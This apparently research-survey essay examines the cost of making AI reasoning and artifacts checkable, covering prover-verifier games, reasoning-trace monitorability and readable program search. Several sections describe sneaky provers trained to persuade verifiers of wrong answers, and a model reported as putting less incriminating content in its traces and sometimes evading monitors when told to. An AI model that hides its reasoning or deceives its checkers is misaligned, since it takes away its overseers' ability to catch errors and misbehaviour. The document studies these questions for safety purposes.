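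This matters for an open-ended system because its capability is supposed to keep growing. A verifier that starts at a thousandth of the system's size will eventually be a ten-thousandth of its size. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which trains a model to write mathematical proofs using a second model's judgment as the reward, deals with this by spending more and more computation on labeling new proofs that are hard to check, then training the verifier on them. People can't scale up their own reading like this, so they would have to rely on a chain of models between themselves and the system. The experiment tested only one link of such a chain, on arithmetic.

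### How much of the gap is really due to legibility?

Part of the 20 points probably comes from the experiment's setup, which made the prover use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. A student who had to hand in their rough work as the final proof would also get fewer problems right, because they couldn't try an idea and drop it without confusing the marker. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and say their estimate of the trade-off may be too pessimistic.

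The shared network is another possible cause. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and the researchers suspect this was because the same weights were learning to give wrong answers in the sneaky role. If so, the loss comes from the training method, and two separate networks might avoid it, though both would have to be trained.

The size of the gap also depends on when training stops. Correctness-only training passes through stages that are less accurate but easier to read, and a team could stop at one of them. Kirchner and colleagues say they know of no principled way to choose that point. If an early stage proved as accurate and readable as the checkability-trained model, the game used to train that model would have no advantage over stopping early.

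Other features could make the estimate too low. Grade-school problems are easy and their solutions follow a standard pattern, so a legible solution nearly always exists. On harder problems, the shortest route to an answer may have no simple explanation. The method also needs known answers to train the verifier and to decide which solutions suit the prover's role.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

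Kirchner and colleagues proposed training for correctness and checkability separately, and Kim and Lee tried it in 2026. They first train a solver to get answers right, without requiring its solutions to be readable. They then freeze the solver and train a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator has a faithful role, in which it must keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, in which it must argue convincingly for a wrong one.

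Their solver and translator both start from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier starts from Qwen2-1.5B. Accuracy on 1,024 grade-school math test problems was as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver's solutions after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

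The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 percent of cases, and the accuracy of the translated solutions differs from the solver's by one problem out of 1,024. The loss of accuracy from making answers checkable is effectively gone.

But accuracy is the wrong measure once solving and translating are separate jobs. The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so a translator that wrote nonsense and then copied the answer would also score about 57 percent. A better measure is whether the text before the answer lets a reader tell right from wrong, which Kim and Lee did not test on people. They report that the verifier became harder to fool between the first and second rounds, which is encouraging, but they don't report how many correct solutions it ends up accepting.

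In one of Kim and Lee's examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver finds 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42, and gets 168. Before training, the translator repeated all of this at great length. After eight rounds, it writes only that 42 books went out yesterday and 126 today, and that the answer is 168. The sneaky translator's final version has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. Kim and Lee present the shorter faithful translation as an improvement, but it leaves out the addition, the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. A single example can't show how often this happens, but they report that translations generally got shorter over the rounds, so the frequency should be measured.

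The comparison with ordinary training is also uneven. As Kim and Lee acknowledge, the ordinary prover had no separate space to reason before writing its proof. The 35-point gap therefore reflects both that lack of space and the demand that the prover serve two goals at once. An obvious missing experiment is to let an ordinary prover reason privately first, then train only its final proof for checkability. If that closed the gap, a separate translator would be unnecessary.

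Kim and Lee's version of ordinary training appears to be the only published attempt to reproduce Kirchner and colleagues' result. It confirms that accuracy drops, but it used different models and a somewhat different reward, so the two gaps (35 and 20 points) aren't comparable. Their verifier also has about a fifth as many parameters as their translator, so the two are much closer in size than most of the pairs that worked in the original. When they tried a smaller verifier, legibility improved only a little.

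"Faithful" has a narrow meaning here as well. The translator is instructed to keep the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on whether the final answer matches and on the verifier's score for how convincing the text is. The translator could therefore replace the solver's method with a different argument for the same number. This is fine for someone who only wants to know if the answer is right, but not for someone who wants to know how the system thinks, because the translation may reveal nothing about that. Kirchner and colleagues still see a safety reason for leaving the solver's reasoning alone, since pressure to make it look good might teach a model to hide its intentions.

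### Where the cost goes

Some of the tax becomes extra computation. The solver and the translator are the same size, and each may write up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per problem. If a translation is as long as the original solution, the system writes twice as much for each answer, a tax of roughly 100 percent in Leike's units. Shorter translations reduce the tax. Each of the eight training rounds also requires a new verifier and a new translator. This much computation is practical for arithmetic, and for any system whose owner only needs to translate the artifacts that people want to use.

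A more serious problem arises when the solver is right but nobody can produce an explanation that passes the check. This rarely happens with grade-school problems, but it does happen with expert-level questions. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) describe a system that answers a question first and then rewrites the solution as a series of small steps. Each step changes a list of established facts and must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the question. Language models then judge each step separately. If any step fails and can't be repaired, the system does not certify the answer.

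They tested it on 185 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The solver, which could search the web, got 155 right. The system certified 105 answers and declined the other 80, 58 of which were correct. The requirement therefore withheld 37 percent of the correct answers but roughly halved the error rate among released answers. The solver may have reached some of those 58 answers by bad reasoning, in which case the system was right to decline them. In other cases, the judges may have been too strict.

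Another comparison in the same study isolates the effect of the step-by-step format. Saldivar and Slivinski asked a strong model to certify answers as a whole, without rewriting them, and allowed it to abstain. It certified 148 answers, of which 134 were right, while the step-by-step system certified 105, of which 96 were right. About 91 percent of the certified answers were right in both cases, so the format didn't make them more trustworthy. It gave readers a proof they could inspect, but it produced 38 fewer correct answers out of 185. This is a legibility tax of about 21 percentage points, which wouldn't have shown up in a comparison of the solver's accuracy before and after translation.

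If explanations were required only for release, an open-ended system could still build on the correct answers it failed to explain. A filter would delete those answers, and expert exam questions can't show which of them would have led to something more valuable.

### Explanations that mislead

When a separate model writes the explanations, it has to explain the solver's mistakes too. Kim and Lee's faithful translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and more than 40 percent of their solver's answers were wrong. In theory this does no harm, because the verifier rejects every wrong answer at equilibrium.

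In practice, the adjusted reward for a convincing translation of a wrong answer falls as the translation becomes more convincing. The adjustment applies only to translations that score above their group's average, and the rest get a flat −2. With four translations in a group, the standardised score can't exceed about 1.7, so an above-average translation never gets less than about −1.7. The translator therefore does better by being more convincing than average even when the answer is wrong, so the method relies on the verifier to catch the error.

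Splitting a solution into steps can help with that. Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 proofs and had the same model judge each proof both step by step and as a whole. It caught 90 of the errors when judging step by step and 79 when judging the whole proof. Most of the difference came from hidden premises, where the proof relies on an assumption that it never states. Step-by-step judging caught 29 of those 32 errors, and whole-proof judging caught 20. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. The improvement in catching errors partly makes up for the correct answers lost above, although here too every judge was a model.

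Some errors pass any check of this kind. If the first line of the rewritten solution has "at least" where the question has "at most", the answer can be wrong even if every later step is valid. The sneaky prover's round-3 solution about Shawna's father has a similar error, because its arithmetic is correct but its equation doesn't match the question.

Without a verifier trained against deception, model judges can be erratic on harder mathematics. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof to which a human marker gave 1 point. GPT-5 Mini gave it an average of 2.94 over 16 attempts under one prompt, and a full 7 every time under a longer prompt that included a marking rubric. It marked one inequality as having no clear derivation under the first prompt, but as clear and valid under the second. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that model judges of university-level proofs would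 identify a fatal error and then award generous partial credit anyway. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports errors of both soundness and completeness. A model grader with no reference solution overrated weak proofs by 1.7 points on average, which breaks soundness, but it also broke completeness by failing some correct proofs because they began with a false start.

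### Is the tax smaller in newer models and harder mathematics?

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, tested current models on 382 high-school competition problems. They asked the models to change the style of their proofs and measured how accuracy changed. A solution counted only if the final answer was right and a model judge found the proof complete. The changes below are in percentage points, across 11 models.

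| Instruction | Median change in accuracy | Worst-affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Make the proof easier to follow | −1.8 | −14.7 |
| Make the proof harder to follow | −1.1 | −11.8 |
| Use less computation | −2.3 | −13.4 |
| Use more computation | +0.5 | −13.4 |
| Be somewhat shorter | −5.5 | −15.6 |
| Be much shorter | −10.9 | −31.7 |

Asking a typical model for a proof that is easier to follow reduces its performance very little. Asking for one that is harder to follow reduces it almost as much, so a good part of the loss may come from adding any instruction about style. Asking for a shorter proof reduces performance far more, because models cut steps that the proof needs. Judging legibility by length would therefore substantially reduce performance and might make proofs harder to check, as in the library example.

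The gain from the first instruction was also small. By the rating formula that Petrov and colleagues use, the median improvement means the judge would prefer the simplified proof about 54 percent of the time. These models already write fairly readable proofs by default, so the experiment doesn't compare them with models optimized purely for performance. They may have lost some capability when they were trained to write readably, and this test can't detect that loss.

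The more accurate models tended to write slightly simpler proofs, and GPT-5.4, one of the three most accurate, wrote the simplest. If capability required unreadable proofs, we would expect the reverse. But companies train their models in very different ways, and a company with a better model may also have worked harder on its writing.

Training related to checking can even improve performance. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to judge their own solutions, with no direct reward for producing better ones. On six mathematics benchmarks, these models matched and sometimes beat models trained to produce solutions, and their reasoning was shorter. This suggests that effort spent on verification need not reduce performance, but it doesn't show that the solutions became easier for others to check.

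Some of what looks like a tax when a model solves word problems is part of the task when it writes a proof. A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* rewards the model for proofs that hold up when checked. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without a requirement to be checkable gave right answers with terrible explanations, which in theorem proving would be failed attempts.

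The strictest form of checking requires a formal proof that a computer verifies line by line, and it has reduced performance much more than less strict forms. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that the best formal model solved under 19 percent of PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, while the best model writing ordinary prose solved almost 83 percent of the subset that people graded. Those figures are from mid-2025, so they may be a poor guide to the gap today.

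### Working without an answer key

Both versions of the game require knowing which answers are right. The final number is a good enough guide on grade-school problems, but not on harder ones. *The Open Proof Corpus* found that models with about the same final-answer accuracy differ a lot in how often their proofs are valid. A verifier trained on final answers alone would learn to approve some invalid proofs.

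Programs are a natural next step because people can often test what a program does. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extended the prover-verifier framework with new protocols for exchanges between the two sides and tried it on code validation. A test suite can replace an answer key only to the extent that it covers what the program might do. Using ready-made models without any training avoids the need for a key but gives up the guarantee of soundness. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which has an untrained prover and verifier deliberate over an answer, makes no claim of formal soundness and warns that the prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively.

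An open-ended system would produce results that nobody can check against a known answer. Its designers could train the translator and verifier on solved problems and hope that the skill carries over to unsolved ones. Kirchner and colleagues raise that possibility, but they trained on a single dataset and didn't test it. The translator would also have to keep up with a solver that changes as it discovers things, whereas Kim and Lee kept their solver frozen throughout. If the translator falls behind, it will give people confident explanations of work it hasn't learned to explain, and measuring the solver's accuracy won't reveal the problem.

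## What does readable reasoning cost in current models?

Most current language models work through a problem in writing before they answer it. This writing, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words. A translator can make the finished solution checkable even if the trace stays unreadable. Requiring the trace itself to be readable is a stronger demand, because it restricts how the model works on the problem.

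Developers want readable traces mainly for safety. A person or a second model can check a trace for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't, and step in. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says this monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour in its models. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile". Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can tell from a trace what the model is doing. It differs from legibility, because a trace can be easy to read and still leave out what the monitor needs.

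### Training on answers alone

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the best-known account of how traces become hard to read. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers describe a model called R1-Zero, which wrote 16 responses to each training question. An automatic check rewarded correct final answers and correct formatting, and neither reward depended on what the reasoning said. Training then compared the reward r of response i with the rewards of the whole group:

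$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. The same A applies to the whole response, so if a correct response contains a clever change of method and a pointless switch into Chinese, both get the same credit. Any habit that happens to accompany correct answers can therefore spread, even if it makes the text harder to read, because the rule doesn't take readability into account.

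DeepSeek left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could find. People have the same worry about restricting open-ended systems, though here every question had a known answer. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

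Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage of training at which this mixing appears. They gave Chinese versions of 500 competition problems to a family of models and counted how often the responses switched language.

| Model | Training | Problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction only | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Also human examples and preferences | 8.8% |
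| QwQ-32B-Preview | Also reinforcement learning on correct answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | A later model trained in the same general way | 29.2% |

Training on human examples suppressed language mixing, and training on answers brought it back much more strongly. Li and colleagues suspect that the developers of QwQ-32B added some rule about language, which would explain the lower figure in the last row. R1-Zero switched language less often than its successor R1, even though DeepSeek had specifically trained R1 not to switch. Li and colleagues think how they sampled responses may explain this.

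Language mixing is also a mild kind of unreadability. A mathematician who knows both languages can follow a sentence that puts the Chinese word for "similar" before the English word "triangles". The capability lost by removing language mixing is therefore a poor guide to the capability lost by removing text that nobody can follow.

### A reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek trained R1 with a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that belong to the target language. If the target is English, a 1,000-word trace with 800 English words earns 0.8. DeepSeek added this number to the rest of the reward.

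Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, ignore the formatting reward, and take a group of four responses instead of 16.

| Response | Total reward | A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in English | 2.0 | 1.18 |
| Correct, one-fifth in Chinese | 1.8 | 0.78 |
| Wrong, all in English | 1.0 | −0.78 |
| Wrong, one-fifth in Chinese | 0.8 | −1.18 |

The correct response with some Chinese in it still has a clearly positive A, so the model can keep switching languages where that makes the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. If all four responses are correct, however, the rewards are 2.0, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.8, and A is 1 for the English responses and −1 for the mixed ones, so training rewards only the choice of language. This is harmless on easy problems, which the model gets right anyway. But the same thing happens when all four responses are wrong. On the hardest problems, which an open-ended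 system would face constantly, the model would learn to stop switching before training had shown whether switching could help.

DeepSeek measured the effect by training a small, 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. The traces kept to one language throughout with the reward, but gradually mixed languages more without it. The model trained with the reward did about as well on mathematics and slightly worse on coding, though *DeepSeek-R1* gives these results only as graphs. The company accepted the loss because people prefer readable traces. But a confused trace written entirely in English would earn the full reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance a model would lose by reasoning clearly.

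Li and colleagues found a larger loss with a blunter method. They blocked the unmodified QwQ-32B-Preview from producing any English words when the question was in Chinese, and its accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems. The same restriction raised its accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a particular switch between languages would help or harm, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

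The block filtered the output of a model that had already learned to switch languages freely, whereas DeepSeek's method adds a reward term during training. The blocked model had no chance to adapt, so the 5.6-point loss probably overstates what a model would lose if it had trained under the restriction from the start. The two experiments also used different models and tests, so the difference between their results is not a reliable measurement.

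### Does the unreadable text do any work?

These results have two possible explanations. The unreadable text may be useful because it helps the model reason better than ordinary prose would. If so, removing it should lower accuracy even after retraining, especially on hard problems. Or the text may be a by-product that persisted because nothing in training penalised it. In that case, retraining should remove it with little loss of accuracy, and accuracy should sometimes improve.

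Several results support the first reading. When Li and colleagues followed a smaller model through training, it switched languages more often over time, and responses that switched did better than single-language responses to the same questions. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models mix languages more on harder tasks, and much more in their reasoning than in their final answers. *x1* (2026) trained a model to choose the language it thinks in. On a set of hard competition problems, responses that had come to mix languages more showed a net gain of 0.85 percent, compared with 0.11 percent for those that had come to mix less. On an easier set, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.21 percent.

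These are correlations, and some of them would also appear if the model were just struggling with hard problems. Li and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes switches completely to another language when it is stuck, and often fails anyway.

The retraining results are better evidence because they test where the two readings differ. DeepSeek's mathematics result fits the by-product reading, and its coding result weakly supports the other. The classifier suggests that each reading is right about some language switches, since telling them apart would not help if they all had the same effect. Most of the capability lost by preventing language mixing therefore looks avoidable with training.

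We can't assume the same for stranger text. One test is to delete the unreadable passages from a trace and have the model finish from what is left. If accuracy falls, the passages may have been useful, but the model may also have done worse because it never saw traces with missing passages in training. A better experiment would repeat DeepSeek's comparison with a reward for being understood, and give both models the same amount of computation.

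Some models do part of their reasoning in internal numerical states instead of words. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) tested whether people could recover the reasoning steps from those states. Where a model needed the states to perform well, fairly simple methods could find the expected steps when the answer was right, but less readily when it was wrong. So wordless reasoning may be partly recoverable. But researchers have to know what reasoning to look for, which they wouldn't for a new discovery, and the methods work least well on the mistakes that an overseer most needs to catch.

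### Are better models harder to follow?

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models and measured how much each model's traces helped a weaker one. They gave the weaker model the first part of a trace and checked whether it could reach the right answer from there. They repeated this with longer and longer portions and averaged the results to get a measure they call transfer utility. For example, if a weaker model answered correctly 20 percent of the time after a quarter of the trace, 40 percent after half, 60 percent after three-quarters and 80 percent after all of it, the transfer utility would be 50 percent.

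The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic section of a law school admissions test. The two weaker models had 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. Seven of the 12 models show the pattern.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
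| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the highest-performing models produce the least useful traces. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exactly reversed. Their table hardly supports such a general conclusion. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are among the four most accurate models and among the three with the most useful traces. When we rank all 12 models by overall accuracy and by transfer utility, the correlation between the two rankings is only about −0.17, and it is roughly zero without GPT-OSS-120B.

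Length matters more, with a correlation of 0.68 between a trace's length and how much it helped the weaker models. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average and OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716. A strong model can skip steps that a weaker reader needs, so part of making its reasoning readable is writing those steps down. That would take extra computation but wouldn't reduce accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues point to earlier work in which training models to write reasoning that transfers to others improved their capabilities, though that work didn't test legibility. They leave open whether the trade-off is unavoidable or whether developers haven't trained for both capability and legibility.

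In a further experiment, a weak model acted as a monitor and judged whether whole traces were correct. Its score, out of 1, combined the share of flagged traces that were wrong with the share of wrong traces it flagged. On mathematics traces with planted errors, it scored 0.93 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.83 for GPT-OSS-120B. On errors the models had made themselves, it scored 0.80 and 0.47, respectively. It scored 0.63 for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which is less accurate than GPT-OSS-120B but was easier to check. On graduate-level science, transfer utility no longer predicted the monitor's performance after controlling for trace length, probably because a small monitor lacks the necessary scientific knowledge.

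No human readers took part. The transfer test used only problems that all the large models had solved, so it left out the problems that only the best model could solve, which are the closest thing in such a test to a discovery.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where Astra was instructed to avoid detection, OpenAI's monitors sometimes missed what it was doing. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths, so shorter traces alone probably don't explain it.

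OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but the drop in flags would be stronger evidence if monitorability had stayed the same.

Too much changed between the two models to conclude that Astra gained its extra capability by giving up monitorability. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so more of the work can happen before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed because they feared other companies would copy the design and go further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. They were not alarmed because the design had necessarily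 made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. This would help with Leike's problem that even a small tax can be too much for a company whose competitors avoid it.

To measure the cost directly, OpenAI would need to train a second Astra that remains as monitorable as Sol. A cheaper option is to replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, if the smaller one is as accurate and easier to monitor. The extra computation is called a monitorability tax. If the large model needs 1,000 tokens at 4 units of computation each and the small one needs 6,000 tokens at 1 unit each, the totals are 4,000 and 6,000 units, so the tax is 50 percent. This works only for tasks that the small model can do given enough time, which excludes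 discoveries that only the large model can make.

### Readable traces and learnable discoveries

Even a trace that anyone can read may not show which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a trace by having the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. A step was important if the model reached its original answer much more often with it than without it. In one geometry problem, the model considers whether it has made an error in the setup, and later whether it has put point A in the wrong place. The two steps look equally routine, but the first made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its original answer, while the second raised that chance from about 52 to about 94 percent.

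Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the noise in the measurements allowed. Training a model for this task brought it close to that limit on responses with wrong answers, but improved it only slightly on correct responses. This is a problem for people who want to learn from a discovery, because the correct responses are the ones they would need to study.

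Du and colleagues, though, measure how much a step matters to the model, which may differ from how much it matters to a student. A step that the model would almost certainly have found anyway counts as unimportant, even if it is the one idea a student was missing. With a small model that reasoned at length, 61 percent of responses were more likely than not to end in the correct answer from the first step on. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began writing. But each of the 50 continuations contained its own reasoning, so the result shows only that the model didn't need that particular line of reasoning. The experiment used small models on school and competition mathematics, with other models as judges, so how much a person could learn from such traces is still untested.

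Transfer utility comes closer to measuring learnability, but it tests whether a trace helps with the problem it was written for, and learnability is about doing better on later problems. A suitable test would have readers study the traces from ten problems, then check whether they did better on an eleventh without seeing its trace. Go players improved in a similar way by studying AlphaGo's moves, which came with no written reasoning.

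## What does it cost to search only among artifacts people can read?

Most of the experiments so far tested models on questions with known answers. When a system searches for something new, nobody knows what the best artifact is or whether a readable version of it exists. Its designers can still limit the search to artifacts that people can read, and the performance they give up depends on how they do this.

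### Limits, penalties and filters

The strictest way to keep artifacts readable is to limit the representation, for example by letting the search build only formulas or short programs. A complexity penalty in the reward is less strict, lowering an artifact's score for each extra line or term. Designers can also use a release condition, which filters out unreadable results only after the search has finished.

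With a penalty, the search looks for the artifact a with the highest value of

$$S(a)-\lambda\,C(a),$$

where S is the score on the task, C is the complexity, and λ sets how many points each unit of complexity costs. Suppose a search has found four programs for the same task, and complexity means the number of lines.

| Program | Task score | Value at λ = 0.1 | Value at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
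| 10 lines | 80 | 79 | 75 |
| 20 lines | 83 | 81 | 73 |
| 30 lines | 88 | 85 | 73 |
| 100 lines | 92 | 82 | 42 |

Without a penalty, the search selects the 100-line program. At λ = 0.1 it selects the 30-line program, which scores 4 points lower on the task than the 100-line program, and at λ = 0.5 it selects the 10-line program, which scores 12 points lower than the 100-line program.

The 20-line program can't win at any λ, because it beats the 10-line program only if λ is below 0.3 and the 30-line program only if λ is above 0.5. So if people can read at most 20 lines, a hard limit would lower the score by 9 points, while a penalty strong enough to keep out the longer programs would lower it by 12. A filter at the end does as well as the hard limit if the search has kept all four programs, but if it has kept only the winner, the filter rejects that program and people get nothing.

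Line counts are a crude measure of readability. A 10-line program can be cryptic, and a model that writes a shorter proof may leave out steps the reader needs, as Petrov and colleagues found.

### Programs

FunSearch, DeepMind's system from 2023, searches for programs that construct a solution instead of searching for the solution directly. One of its problems was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. By reading a successful program, the researchers noticed that it treated some groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then searched only among solutions with that symmetry and improved on their own result.

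AlphaEvolve, a later system from the same company, can rewrite whole codebases. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the system builds on the most promising ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a rule the system found for scheduling work in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind adds that engineers can read the rule, debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75 percent of the time and beat it 20 percent of the time. A search limited to code can therefore reach new results, but we can't say how much the limit held the system back without a comparable search in some unreadable form.

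*ResearchEVO* (2026), a paper by the developers of a rival system, disputes that AlphaEvolve's results are readable. It calls the data-centre improvements black boxes and describes AlphaEvolve's most famous mathematical result as a set of coefficients whose optimality nobody can explain. That result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. Google DeepMind claims that 48 is an improvement, not that it is optimal. Anyone can check the method by multiplying out the terms, but the coefficients don't show why 48 multiplications are enough. Both companies' teams have something to promote, but Google's engineers had been running the scheduling rule's code for over a year, so their description of it deserves more weight.

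AlphaEvolve found those coefficients by evolving a program that searched for them and output a list of numbers. People may be unable to read a program's output even if they can read the program, so designers would have to specify which of the two a readability rule covers.

Readable notation also doesn't guarantee that experts find a design intuitive. AlphaEvolve wrote one chip improvement in Verilog, the standard language of chip designers, and the change had to pass tests showing that the circuit still computed the same function. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported another circuit, which its chief scientist Jeff Dean called "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next generation of AI chips. A filter that kept only designs experts found natural might have rejected that circuit, even though it would have passed a test of its function.

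Programs can also become harder to read as a search goes on. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. On mathematical tasks, the best program in a typical run was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On programming-contest problems, where the runs started from large programs, neither the length nor the number of constants grew. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although edits to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. People can easily read a constant such as 0.8137, but they can't tell from it why that value works and 0.7 doesn't.

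A search can keep readable programs without penalising the others by storing both. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that such systems can use program length and code complexity as measures of diversity. The MAP-Elites technique sorts artifacts into categories and keeps the best in each. If the categories were ranges of length, the archive would keep all four programs in the table above. People could pick the longest one they could read, and the search could keep building on the 100-line program. Some of the search's effort would go to short programs that never score best, but that is probably a small loss.

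These searches also take up people's time. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. A search among artifacts people can't read would need the same constraints, and people might take longer to notice that one was missing.

### Formulas, code and networks compared

To measure how much capability is lost by requiring a readable form, researchers need to search for the same thing in both readable and unreadable forms. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) come close to doing this. The artifacts are rules for training agents by trial and error. People usually write these rules, but a computer can also search for them by testing candidates on agents and keeping the ones that help the agents learn.

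The unreadable version of a rule is a neural network that takes in facts about the training so far and outputs the next adjustment to the agent. Goldie and colleagues produced readable versions in two ways. The first, which they call symbolic distillation, was to search for a formula that gives nearly the same outputs as the network. The second was to give a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, a rule written by people and ask it to propose better code, showing it how each earlier proposal performed.

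They tested the rules on the tasks used in the search and on unfamiliar ones, such as simulated walking robots and simple video games.

| Rule | Inputs | Formula fitted to the network | Code from the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on how far an agent's behaviour may change | 7 | About as good as the network | Worse on familiar tasks, best on new ones |
| Simple optimizer | 8 | Struggled | Best on both |
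| Detailed optimizer | About 20 | Failed | Failed |
| Detailed optimizer with memory | 20 | Not attempted | Better than the network on new tasks |

The readable forms did well when the rule had few inputs and failed on the detailed optimizer without memory. In the last row, the language model's code did well mostly because it stayed close to Adam, a standard optimizer written by people. Code that used more of the inputs gave much worse results. The language model's code also had the advantage of a learning rate tuned separately for each task.

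These failures may reflect the difficulty of the search more than any limit of formulas or code. A good formula with 20 inputs could exist even though the search never found it. Goldie and colleagues saw the formula search settle on simple, almost constant rules, and many of the language model's programs crashed. For rules with memory, the formula would also need inputs from earlier moments, and 19 inputs over 20 moments would make 380 variables, too many for the search. The language model dates from early 2025, and a current one might work better with 20 inputs. If so, part of the loss in capability would disappear even if the requirement stayed the same.

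The study also contains a small test of a complexity penalty. The software that searches for formulas can choose one that balances accuracy against simplicity. Goldie and colleagues found that the most accurate formula consistently trained better agents, so they ignored the simpler choice. They don't report how much better those agents were.

They judged readability themselves, rating the networks bad, the formulas medium because they contained many unexplained constants, and the language model's code good, partly because the model explained each proposal in plain English. Such an explanation helps only if it is true. They didn't test whether readers of any version could predict what a rule would do, and they ran each search only once.

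### Chips and detectors

Physical designs give a sharper contrast because engineers can compare them with conventional ones. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton used deep learning to design radio-frequency chips, which handle wireless signals. Engineers normally build the metal parts of these chips from standard shapes they know how to analyse. The program could place metal almost anywhere, and many of its layouts look random. Sengupta has said that people can't really understand these designs, but that the designs can work better than conventional ones. He has also said that human designers still need to correct the program's mistakes.

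A rule allowing only standard shapes would have excluded these chips. But the difference in performance doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because people designed the conventional chips and a program designed the strange ones. A fair comparison would have the same program search only among standard shapes. The program might find conventional-looking chips that are better than any an engineer has drawn.

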